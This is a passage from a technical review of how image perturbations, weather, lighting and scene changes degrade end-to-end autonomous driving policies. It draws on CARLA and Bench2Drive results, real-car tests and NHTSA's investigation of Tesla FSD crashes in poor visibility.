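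The newer version adds effects that continue from frame to frame. Simulated raindrops land on the lens, slide down and drift out of view, and snow falls more slowly and builds up. These effects test lasting bias better than noise that changes completely between frames. Another option damages only the areas, such as lane markings, where a saliency map (an estimate of which pixels most affect the network's output) has high values.

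Road shape also matters, since a car that pulls slightly left may stay on a straight road but run off a tight right-hand bend. Leonhard and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary search to vary the number of bends, their sharpness, the perturbation and its intensity together. To give the search a starting order, they ranked 49 perturbations by how much each harmed DAVE-2 in 2,450 test scenarios. The search finds failures efficiently, but because it looks for the worst combinations, its share of failures is a poor estimate of how often a car would fail in ordinary use.

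### Five planners with a noisy camera

The best matched results for larger planners come from an appendix in which Fang and colleagues ran five models, without adapting them, on ten Bench2Drive routes, once with clean images and once with severity-5 Gaussian noise. Success and collision figures are percentages of routes.

| Planner | Driving score, clean → noisy | Score lost | Success | Collision |
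|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.00 → 68.63 | 23% | 70 → 40 | 20 → 40 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.57 → 40.56 | 51% | 60 → 10 | 20 → 80 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.42 → 50.01 | 32% | 40 → 20 | 30 → 70 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.34 → 38.74 | 30% | 30 → 30 | 50 → 70 |
| TCP-traj | 54.56 → 52.14 | 4% | 20 → 20 | 60 → 70 |

With only ten routes, each route counts for 10 percentage points. TCP-traj's extra collision could easily be due to chance. SparseDriveV2's increase from two routes with a collision to eight is much less likely to be. Across all five models, routes with a collision rose from 18 to 33 out of 50, and successful routes fell from 22 to 12. Those 50 results are not independent, because every model drove the same ten routes, but no model improved on any of the three measures.

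As a baseline, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues built a controller in *Comfortably Stuck* that ignores every sensor, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the planned route. It scored 48.57 on Dev10, the same ten-route subset. With noisy cameras, DriveTransformer and SparseDriveV2 both scored lower than this controller, so noisy images seem to have been worse for them than no images.

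The blind-controller baseline also makes TCP-traj's steadiness under noise less impressive. TCP-traj's clean score was only six points above the baseline's, so it had little image-based skill to lose. SimLingo lost 20 points but still had by far the best score under noise, and it successfully completed twice as many routes as TCP-traj.

None of the five appears in the open-loop noise tests by Fang and colleagues, so these results can't show whether a larger shift in the planned path goes with a larger loss in driving score. The closed-loop test also covers only Gaussian noise. Snow caused more collisions than noise in most of the team's open-loop results, but whether it is also worse when the planner controls the car remains an open question.

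### How a stuck car can look robust

Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score, which can make a perturbation appear to improve the driving. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable only if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits in every frame. A stationary car always meets these limits, so a perturbation that makes the car stop can raise the score.

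A moving car seldom gets a good comfort score, partly because of coding errors that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues identified in *Comfortably Stuck*. The scoring code assumes 10 frames per second, but CARLA records 20, which doubles the measured jerk. The code also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates appear about 57 times too high. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time the car stood still. UniAD and VAD had the highest comfort scores and the lowest driving scores, and both were stationary for nearly half the time.

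A policy's comfort score can rise when perturbed images make it drive worse. In an invented example, a policy finishes its route in 40 seconds on clean images but exceeds a comfort limit in every segment, so it scores 0. In fog, it drives just as roughly for 10 seconds, then stops for an obstacle that isn't there and waits for 30 seconds. Its score rises to 75 per cent because it doesn't exceed any limits while stopped.

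Fixing the code errors does not fully correct the comfort score, because time spent waiting still counts as comfortable. After the fixes, the score's correlation with time stationary was still 0.66. It fell to 0.06 when the team divided the route into 100 equal lengths and scored comfort by distance. The corrected scores changed the ranking considerably. SparseDriveV2, which seldom stood still, rose from last of the eight to fourth.

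*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also attributes its planner's low comfort score partly to Bench2Drive's rule that a single bad frame fails a segment. A comfort score that holds up under noise is weak evidence of robustness unless it is reported with route completion and time stationary. Collision counts also need those figures, since a car that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything. The driving score is more reliable because it falls with route completion, but it doesn't distinguish a sensible stop in dense fog from a policy that has got stuck.

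A flaw in Bench2Drive's steering may matter even more. Most planners output a path, which a controller turns into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller instead steers towards a target point on the route whenever the angle to that point is smaller than the angle to the planner's path, or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios this replaced the planner's steering in more than half of the frames.

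When the team disabled the replacement, UniAD's driving score on Dev10 fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and it completed no routes successfully, which means much of its apparent skill had come from the controller. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49.

*Comfortably Stuck* doesn't test noisy images, but its findings imply that such tests can overstate a planner's robustness. The target point comes from the planned route, so camera noise can't move it. If the controller keeps steering towards that point, it corrects the drift that a closed-loop test should expose, and a fragile planner looks robust. This doesn't explain the results for SparseDriveV2 or SimLingo, whose released code doesn't pass their paths to the default controller.

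A distribution shift already affects scores on unperturbed images. UniAD was trained with target points about 5 metres ahead, but the benchmark typically places them about 65 metres ahead. Moving them closer raised UniAD's score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. A perturbation test with the benchmark's default settings therefore adds image noise to a policy that is already receiving unfamiliar input.

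### Perturbed images on a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, took both kinds of measurement on the same policy, using a real Volkswagen Passat for the closed loop. Software in the car altered each camera frame before it reached the policy, another DAVE-2-type network. The network controlled only the steering, at a fixed 20 km/h, so it could not slow down when the image was poor.

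The test took place on a public street with no lane markings, where parked cars partly blocked the lane. The network had been trained on 150 drives along that street. Before the live tests, the team ran it on 3,840 recorded frames and measured how much each perturbation changed its steering output compared with its output on the clean frames.

In the vehicle tests, the team started each perturbation at severity 5 and lowered the severity after every failure until the car completed the route. They made 119 drives, including those for a separate LiDAR system. That is about one drive per setting, so repeat drives might have changed some of the individual results.

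The road tests left out five camera perturbations, including fog, rain and Poisson noise, because the computer took more than 33 milliseconds per frame to apply them. Fog took 288 milliseconds. A car at 20 km/h moves 1.6 metres in that time, so a failure could have come from the delay instead of the fog.

The table shows some of the other 36. Offline error is the mean squared change in steering, averaged over the five severities.

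| Perturbation | Offline error | Result on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Erratic steering at the start from severity 2 |
| False colour | 1.76 | Collision from severity 3 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at severity 5 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | Completed at severity 5, with very jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Oversteered from severity 3 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Oversteered from severity 3 |
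| Snow | 0.21 | Completed at severity 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Completed at severity 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at severity 5, after 96% of the route |

Across the camera tests, offline error had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that offline results are only a limited guide to such failures, noting that none of the five worst settings offline were among the five worst on the car. This lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a setting tested only once on the car has a failure rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. Dozens of settings therefore tie for worst, and any choice of five among them is close to arbitrary.

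The full results suggest that a large offline error was a good warning of driving failures, at least for this network, but a small one was weak evidence of safety. Six of the perturbations tested on the car had an average offline error above 1, and all six caused failures at severity 3 and above, if not lower. Of the 30 with smaller errors, nine caused a failure at some severity.

Some perturbations made the steering swing so violently at the start that the drive couldn't begin. Others made the car turn too little or too much in a bend. The failures clustered at particular places, including the bends in the middle of the route. In one cluster, the car ran wide and began to recover, but still drifted into cars parked beyond the bend. The same steering error might have done no harm on an empty stretch.

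Some large momentary errors also faded, as the simple model predicts. In offline tests, a change in white balance had almost no effect on average, but in at least one recorded frame it changed the steering by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. On the car, the network still completed the route with the white balance change at full severity.

Completed drives could still be poor. With simulated lightning, the car stayed an average of 0.60 metres from the reference path, but its steering was very jerky. With simulated raindrops, the steering was about a third as jerky, but the car averaged 1.11 metres from the path. This roughly fits the idea that flashes push the steering in varying directions while drops push it steadily one way. However, the drops may not have caused the offset, because the network averaged 1.18 metres from the path even with clean images on a longer version of the route.

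Modular driving systems show a similar mismatch. The LiDAR system in the same study kept about 96 per cent of its detections under impulse noise, yet it failed at all three severities. During the LiDAR drives, nearby vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's output, which barely affects an average over all frames.

The team also drove the full route in real bad conditions, three times in each. The network completed all three drives in normal conditions, but only one on a wet road and none with mud on the windscreen, low sun or real raindrops. A copy fine-tuned on perturbed images completed them all. The raindrop result casts the most doubt on synthetic tests, because the original network had completed the shorter route with simulated drops at their strongest setting, but with real drops all three drives ended between 35 and 61 per cent of the way along the street.

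## Which changes of weather, light and surroundings hurt most?

In the most systematic simulator study, the success rate fell most, by about 31 per cent in each case, when policies trained on country roads drove in town and when policies trained by day drove at night. Replacing the cars on the road with animals lowered it by about 10 per cent, and moderate rain by about 7 per cent. This order is less certain than it looks, because the figures apparently don't all come from the same policies, and the strongest policy lost only 8 points at night. On public roads, the US safety regulator has been investigating crashes of Tesla's driving software in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which the simulator study didn't vary.

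### New towns and new weather in CARLA

For the original CARLA benchmark, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained policies in Town 1, then tested them there and in Town 2, in both the training weather and two held-out weather conditions. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that, on streets without traffic, their imitation policy finished 86 per cent of its routes in the familiar town and weather, 84 per cent in new weather, 40 per cent in the new town and 44 per cent when both were new. New weather alone lowered the completion rate by 2 percentage points, and the new town alone lowered it by 46. The town's effect was probably larger than this, because routes averaged 360 metres in Town 2 and 770 in Town 1, and shorter routes gave the policy fewer chances to make a mistake.

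By 2019, the best policy in the survey's table finished at least 99 per cent of its routes in Town 2, but a policy could pass this test even if it hit something on the way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, which also varies the traffic and ends the drive as a failure after any collision above a set force.

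They studied behaviour cloning, which is imitation learning from a fixed set of recordings. They compared an earlier policy, CIL, with two of their own. CILR has a deeper vision network, and CILRS also learns to predict the car's speed. Each cell gives two success rates in per cent, the first for Town 1 in training weather and the second for Town 2 in new weather.

| Traffic | CIL | CILR | CILRS |
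|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 → 24 | 92 → 66 | 97 → 90 |
| Regular | 60 → 13 | 72 → 54 | 83 → 56 |
| Dense | 21 → 2 | 28 → 13 | 42 → 24 |

Codevilla and colleagues emphasise the effect of traffic. Dense traffic lowered CILRS's score by 55 points even in the familiar town, while the new town and weather lowered it by only 7 points on empty streets. The same change of town and weather lowered it by 27 points in regular traffic, so a test on empty streets can make a policy look much less sensitive to its surroundings than it is.

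The drop also depends on the policy. On the same empty streets, CIL lost 55 points and CILR lost 26. CILRS differs from CILR only in that it is also trained to predict speed, so this training seems to have removed most of the remaining drop.

These tests couldn't show which features of the new conditions caused the failures. The NoCrash table reports results with town and weather changed together. Even changing only the town alters several features at once. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes Town 2 as a smaller version of Town 1 with different textures, and Codevilla and colleagues add that the buildings and shadow patterns differ. A policy that leaves the road in Town 2 may therefore have responded wrongly to a bend, a wall or a shadow.

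The weather settings also change several things at once: soft rain at sunset alters the sky, the light and the road surface. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), an agent did badly in NoCrash's test weather because it stopped moving when it faced sunlight reflected from the ground. This counts as a failure in new weather, although the cause was light. None of the six weather settings was at night.

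Random variation in training also makes the comparison harder. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times with different random seeds and found that its success rate in traffic could change by up to 42 per cent. Two copies that differed only in their seed failed in different ways, one by hitting other vehicles and the other by stopping too often.

### Changing one factor at a time

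Mallak and Maalouf designed their VISTA study to take such bundles apart. Their five factors can take these values:

- scene (rural or urban)
- season (spring, summer, autumn or winter)
- weather (dry, rain or snow)
- time (day or night)
- road users (such as cars or animals)

The distance between a training environment e and a test environment e′ is the number of factors on which they differ:

k = Σᵢ 1[eᵢ ≠ e′ᵢ]

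The term for factor i is 1 if that factor differs between training and testing and 0 if it doesn't, so k is the number of factors that differ. For a policy trained on a rural road on a dry summer day with cars, k = 1 on the same kind of road at night, and k = 2 at night with animals.

With two kinds of road users, the factors allow 96 environments. For any training environment, 8 others differ in one factor, 24 in two and 34 in three. The results for the main training environment cover only 5 of the 8, 7 of the 24 and 3 of the 34.

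The policy drives 100 episodes in each environment. Each episode lasts up to 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or about 6.7 seconds, and counts as a success unless something such as a collision or leaving the road ends it early.

The average losses from a single change were 31.2 per cent for rural to urban, 31.0 for day to night, 15.2 for summer to spring, 10.3 for cars to animals, 9.6 for summer to autumn and 6.9 for dry to rain. The loss from autumn to spring was much larger, at 84.6 per cent.

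The rain figure seems to come from one unusually strong policy. The only rainy environments in the results table are urban, so rain is the only change just for policies trained in a dry town. The one such policy succeeded in 93.1 per cent of its drives in urban rain, a loss of 6.9 points that matches the reported average. The night figure must include much weaker policies, because the strongest policy tested at night lost only 7.9 points. The two averages therefore can't show that rain harms the same policy less than darkness does.

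The autumn-to-spring figure has a similar problem. Mallak and Maalouf describe only one autumn-trained policy, and it was trained on a single recorded drive, so its collapse in spring may be due more to a lack of training data than to the change of season.

It is better to compare one policy across all the environments. The table does this for their strongest design, which uses features from BLIP-2, a large model pretrained on images and text. The policy in the first column of scores was trained only on a rural road on a dry summer day with cars. The second column adds training at night, and the third also adds training in a town by day. Scores are success rates in per cent, and a dash means there is no score.

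| Test environment | Changes from the first training environment | One training environment | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry summer day, cars | 0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Rural, spring | 1 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Rural, night | 1 | 92.1 | – | – |
| Urban | 1 | 60.6 | 70.1 | – |
| Rural, winter with snow | 2 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Rural, night, animals | 2 | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
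| Urban, animals | 2 | 63.6 | – | 87.5 |
| Urban, rain | 2 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Urban, night | 2 | 84.8 | 89.2 | – |
| Urban, night, animals | 3 | 86.0 | – | 86.8 |

For the policy trained in one environment, a change of town was by far the most harmful. It lowered performance by 39 points, five times as much as darkness did. Winter with snow lowered it by less than one point, although synthetic snow was among the most harmful overlays in the nuScenes tests. Those tests used busier scenes and different planners, so the two results don't conflict.

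### When several things change at once

This policy succeeded in 85 per cent of its drives in a town at night, well above its score in the same kind of scene by day. If the effects of the changes simply added up, it would have succeeded in about 53 per cent. Averaged over policies, changing scene and time of day together reduced success by 28.6 per cent, slightly less than changing either alone.

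Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore useful edges at night. That is possible, but it can't explain why the urban score also rose in daytime rain, from 61 to 81 per cent. A simpler explanation is that the recordings show different streets and the dry daytime ones are harder to drive. The study doesn't compare the same street by day and at night.

The choice of recordings also explains why success can appear to rise as more factors change. The policy's average success rate was 89.0 per cent with one change, 87.6 with two and 89.8 with three. The two hardest environments, the dry daytime town with cars and with animals, are in the one-change and two-change groups, and the three-change group has no comparable environment. Without these two environments, the averages fall with each added change, from 96.1 to 91.6 to 89.8.

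Performance fell most when a change of season was combined with a switch from day to night. It fell by 81.0 per cent when spring changed to summer and day to night, and by 82.6 per cent when animals were added as well. Changing autumn to summer and day to night reduced it by 68.8 per cent. Combinations without nightfall did less harm. For example, a change to an urban scene with rain and animals reduced performance by 22.3 per cent.

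Mallak and Maalouf conclude that changes of season and time of day amplify each other. But every night recording in their results table is from summer, so only policies trained in another season could be tested on both changes at once. The spring policy they describe was trained on five drives and the autumn policy on one, both without pretrained features. These results don't show whether the BLIP-2 policy would also perform poorly when both change.

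### More data or more varied data

The study reports that increasing the training set from 5 drives to 14 raised average success in unfamiliar environments by 11.8 points, from 45.4 to 57.2 per cent, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. A policy trained on 5 summer drives scored 52.4 per cent, so adding drives within the same season gained only 4.8 points. A policy trained on a single autumn drive scored 51.5 per cent, more than the one trained on 5 spring drives.

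The content of the recordings may therefore matter as much as their number. Similarly, when Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in CARLA, 10 hours gave the best results in most settings, including the new town and new weather. All the training data came from one small town, so the extra hours were mostly repetition.

The BLIP-2 table mostly supports adding variety to the training data. Training in a town raised success from 64 to 88 per cent in urban scenes with animals and from 81 to 93 per cent in urban rain, but lowered it by about one point in the original environment. Adding night drives on country roads raised the urban daytime score by 9.5 points, even though it added no urban images, but lowered the score on rural nights with animals by 5.4 points. If a policy's true success rate is 80 per cent, chance alone moves a score based on 100 episodes by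 about 4 points either way, so the smaller changes may be noise.

Mallak and Maalouf also recommend training on winter snow if only one factor is likely to change, because the snow-trained policy succeeded in 97.95 per cent of drives with one change. In their results table, the only environment that differs from the snowy training environment in a single factor is the same rural setting with animals added. If the test used the environments in that table, the result doesn't show that a snow-trained policy copes with darkness or towns. With two changes, its success rate fell to 49.1 per cent, about the same as the summer policy's.

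### Network design and pretrained features

The choice of network mattered more than any choice of training data. Mallak and Maalouf compared three small networks trained from scratch: a fully connected network, which links every input pixel to every unit in its first layer; a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image; and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns which to combine.

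A small vision transformer then took features from one of three large pretrained models as input instead of raw pixels. DINO was trained on images without labels, CLIP on images paired with text, and BLIP-2 by connecting an image model to a language model. The pretrained weights stayed frozen, so only the small transformer was trained on driving data.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The mean covers all unfamiliar environments.

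| Policy | Mean | One change | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 36.9 | – | – | – |
| CNN | 40.4 | 40.9 | 39.2 | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 16.8 ms |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 49.2 | 60.5 | 36.9 | about 17 ms |
| Recurrent CNN, 16 frames | 47.0 | 54.0 | 39.4 | 17.3 ms |
| DINO features | 84.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | about 40 ms |
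| CLIP features | 86.4 | 86.9 | 89.2 | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 features | 88.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 2,355 ms |

The CNN and the single-frame vision transformer both succeeded in every drive in their training environment, but their success rates differed in other environments. The CNN's success rate fell 59 points at the first change and hardly any further after that.

Pretrained features brought the largest gain, 27 to 31 points over the same kind of policy trained from scratch, which makes them a strong alternative to latent filters. One likely reason is that the pretrained models had already learned from photographs of towns, snow and darkness, conditions that were missing from the driving policy's own training data. The large models also add many more parameters, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of size from that of broad training data.

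At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, and even DINO takes longer than that to make one decision. BLIP-2 takes more than two seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels over 23 metres. An episode lasts less than seven seconds, so in real time a BLIP-2 policy would make about three decisions. Its high score makes sense only if the simulator pauses until each decision is ready, which is impossible on a real road. CLIP's average success was just 2 points lower than BLIP-2's, and it was about 35 times as fast.

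The 16-frame vision transformer scored 8 points lower than the single-frame version, although several frames could in principle help in rain or darkness, because a detail hidden in one frame may be visible in another. Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame policies as more resilient to the first change, since their scores barely fell. But these policies succeeded in only about 60 per cent of drives in their training environment, so their scores had less room to fall, and after one change they were still lower than the single-frame transformer's. A better way of combining frames might help.

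### What the simulator and the small policies leave untested

A seven-second test can show whether a car leaves its lane, but not whether it can complete a whole journey. VISTA also keeps the car near the recorded route, so the policies didn't have to choose a turn at a junction or deal with drivers who reacted to them. The NoCrash results suggest that this limitation matters, because a new town hurt performance far more when there was traffic.

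The results also give little evidence on whether a policy slows down when it can't see well. The paper says the policies control steering and throttle, but its appendix describes training only on the curvature of the path.

The factors are also coarse. "Night" covers both a lit high street and an unlit lane. No factor represents low sun, although a reflection stopped the agent in CARLA and low sun caused failures in the real-car tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

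The larger planners that researchers now favour may behave differently from these small policies. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive, on real nuScenes recordings with a hazard in the car's path. It added an artificial obstruction to the image, either over the hazard or away from it. At night, AutoVLA planned to travel 2.75 metres further when the obstruction covered the hazard, and its collision rate rose by 4.4 percentage points. Qwen-Drive planned a path half a metre shorter, but its collision rate still rose by 9.0 points.

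In rain, the increase in collisions was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that rain is safer, because the test had only 186 rain scenes, compared with 1,040 at night. The experiment also measures the effect of hiding a hazard in each condition rather than the effect of rain or darkness itself.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. FSD is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras and requires a human driver to supervise it. Four reported crashes prompted the evaluation. Each happened after the car entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility, and in one the car killed a pedestrian.

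By the time NHTSA closed that phase on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), finds that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

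Tesla had developed an update to the part of FSD that detects poor visibility. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related. In July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The analysis was still open at that point, and NHTSA had not made a final decision on whether FSD has a defect.

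NHTSA's first request to Tesla in the investigation concerned FSD's ability to detect and respond to hazards in poor visibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA alleges a narrower defect, that FSD fails to detect when its own vision has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately. A system whose network drives badly in fog would not have this defect if it recognised the fog and alerted the driver in time.

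A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. That change could make a crash more likely without changing how the driving network behaves.

Even the missed vehicles are hard to interpret as evidence about the network. Dust may have hidden a car completely, in which case the mistake was driving too fast for the visibility. Or the car may have been faintly visible and the network missed it, which would be a failure of robustness in the narrower sense. It isn't clear from the published summaries which happened. The investigation also covers every version of FSD, so the crashes may involve networks of different designs.

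The crashes can't show whether glare is more dangerous than night or rain. NHTSA selected them because visibility was poor, and its definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can clear. It notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. There is also no count of the miles FSD drove safely in glare or fog. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't give a crash rate for these conditions.

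NHTSA has also asked for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would come closest to a robustness test, because they would show how much perception worsens in each condition, separately from how the warning system or the driver responds. Another request covers material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

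## Why do irrelevant details change what the policy does?

An irrelevant detail can push a policy's latent state, the vector of numbers in which the network summarises the scene, into a region that training never covered. It can also act as a false cue if it happened to accompany a particular action in the training data. Some policies have the opposite fault and look robust only because they hardly use the image. There is evidence for all three problems, though the most direct work on shifts in the latent state comes from games and robot arms. In the best-controlled driving test, strong planners mostly ignored harmless objects and failed far more often by not reacting to unfamiliar objects that blocked the road.

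### Drift in latent space

Many policies have two parts. An encoder f turns the image o into a latent state z = f(o), and a smaller network, the policy head, turns z into an action. Training fits the head only at the latent states that training images produce. If a new billboard moves z away from those states, the head still outputs an action, but it was not trained to choose a sensible one there.

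In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) measured where the latent state moves when the graphics change. They built a simple game in which an agent runs right past gaps and walls, and trained the agent with fixed graphics. They then froze the encoder and changed the background, added moving shapes that resembled the agent, or changed the agent's appearance.

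The team used principal component analysis to describe the drift. This method finds the direction along which the training latents vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first of the 256 directions accounted for about 60 per cent of the training variance, and the first ten together accounted for more than 88 per cent.

If Δμᵢ is the change in the average latent state along direction i, the share of the drift that falls in the ten leading directions is:

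share = (Δμ₁² + … + Δμ₁₀²) / (Δμ₁² + … + Δμ₂₅₆²)

The share was 88 per cent for new backgrounds, 96 per cent for the added shapes and 85 per cent for a new-looking agent. The new graphics therefore moved the latent state mostly along directions that the encoder already used to represent the game. Similarly, in a driving policy, a shadow could shift the latent state in the same direction as a move towards the kerb, making the car steer away even though it is no closer to the kerb.

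The comparison probably inflates these shares, because the training images covered many positions in the game while the test images kept the position fixed. The average latent state would have differed between the two sets even with the original graphics, and that difference would tend to follow the leading training directions. Zelezetsky and colleagues also report that about 99 per cent or more of the change in variance fell in the same ten directions. That figure means little, because fixing the position removes variance from those directions whatever the graphics do.

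Better evidence is that the test latents varied along nearly the same directions as the training latents. The 100 leading directions of each set were closely aligned, except near the end of the list. In two simulated control tasks with real video as the background, 94 to 98 per cent of the average drift again fell in the first ten directions for encoders trained on the task. The pattern was weaker for DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model with frozen weights, when the video backgrounds were severe.

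### Testing the idea with noise

If drift along the leading directions causes the failures, practising with such drift should reduce them. Zelezetsky and colleagues therefore added noise to the latent state during training:

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ σᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is a leading direction, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the training latents along it, εᵢ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution, and pᵢ sets the strength. The sum covers only one to four directions, depending on the task.

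The noise raised the agent's peak return in the running game by up to 20 per cent. It worked best at a strength of about 0.9, and stronger noise lowered the return. Agents trained with the noise also beat agents trained with the same algorithm without it on all five games tested from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, although a different method was clearly best on one game. In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a door, the average reward was about 20 with the noise and 13 without.

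The team also tried noise of equal strength in every direction, and the agent did worse than with no noise. They conclude that the benefit comes from choosing the leading directions. But this control changes the amount of noise as well as its direction. It disturbs all 256 numbers, including combinations of them that scarcely vary in training, where even modest noise far exceeds the normal variation. A fairer control would have used the same total amount of noise along randomly chosen directions.

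When the team inverted the colours, or changed the background, shapes and agent together, the latent state moved partly outside the leading directions and the method's advantage shrank, as the drift account predicts. The team did not test a driving policy, so it remains open whether fog or a strange billboard produces the same kind of drift in a planner.

Relevant and irrelevant changes to the image can move the latent state in the same direction. A filter that removes the directions associated with background changes could therefore also remove information about the agent's position.

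### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A policy can also fail on images that its encoder represents well, because it learned to base an action on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with an imagined car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can fit the recordings well by braking when the light is on. But when that policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to brake. A second policy, trained with the dashboard covered, has to rely on seeing pedestrians instead and drives well, even though it has less information.

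The confusion is between two probabilities:

p(brake | light on) and p(brake | do(light on))

The first probability is how often the expert brakes in recorded frames where the light is on, and it is close to one. The second is how often the expert would brake if someone else switched the light on. The expert ignores the light, so switching it on would not change how often the expert brakes. Imitation learning fits the first probability, but a policy that has to cope with new conditions needs the second.

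De Haan and colleagues tested policies with a cue similar to the dashboard light in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the cue was a number printed on the screen that showed the previous action. In an open-loop test on Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings more accurately than a policy trained on the ordinary screen, but it scored lower when it played the game.

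To test whether the printed number caused the failure, the team compressed each Pong screen into 30 values and trained a single policy that could work with any subset of them. They then had it play with different subsets and favoured those that scored well. The subset they found kept the ball and paddles but left out the printed number. Using this subset, the policy scored as well as one trained on ordinary screens compressed in the same way. This recovery is strong evidence that the policy had been using the number as a shortcut.

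The repair depended on each input number representing a different thing. When the team deliberately mixed the inputs in one control task, the return fell from −137 to −145 using trial runs, and from −140 to −165 using an expert's answers. The shared directions that Zelezetsky and colleagues found suggest that ordinary encoders also mix different things together.

### Copying the previous action

In driving, the misleading cue a policy is most likely to learn is often the car's own recent behaviour. Suppose an expert brakes twice during a one-minute drive recorded at ten frames per second. The expert's action changes only four times in 600 frames, when each braking starts and ends. A policy that repeats the previous action is therefore right in more than 99 per cent of the frames, but it never starts to brake when it controls the car.

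De Haan and colleagues cite Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's past positions as input. The policy with past positions fitted held-out recordings better. When driving, however, it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269 on the study's measure) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely between runs.

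*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) distinguishes this copycat habit from inertia, in which a policy given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Codevilla and colleagues added speed prediction to CILRS to counter inertia. According to the paper, each such remedy addresses one kind of shortcut, and nobody has shown that these remedies transfer to other kinds.

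Some researchers blame covariate shift for these failures instead of causal confusion. The two explanations overlap, because the brake light is a reliable guide while the expert is driving and becomes a bad one only when the policy's own actions decide when it comes on. The distinction still matters for the remedy. Recording more expert driving won't remove a shortcut that is right throughout the recordings, but asking the expert what to do in situations the policy has caused can expose it.

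### When the policy barely uses the image

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much the nuScenes planner VAD depends on its cameras. They used a version whose planner also receives the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate. They corrupted the images, replaced them with blank ones, or changed only the speed reading.

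| Input to VAD | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 45.5 |
| Snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 36.1 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 34.3 |
| Glare | 0.44 | 0.26 | 41.7 |
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.0 |
| Clean images, speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 45.5 |

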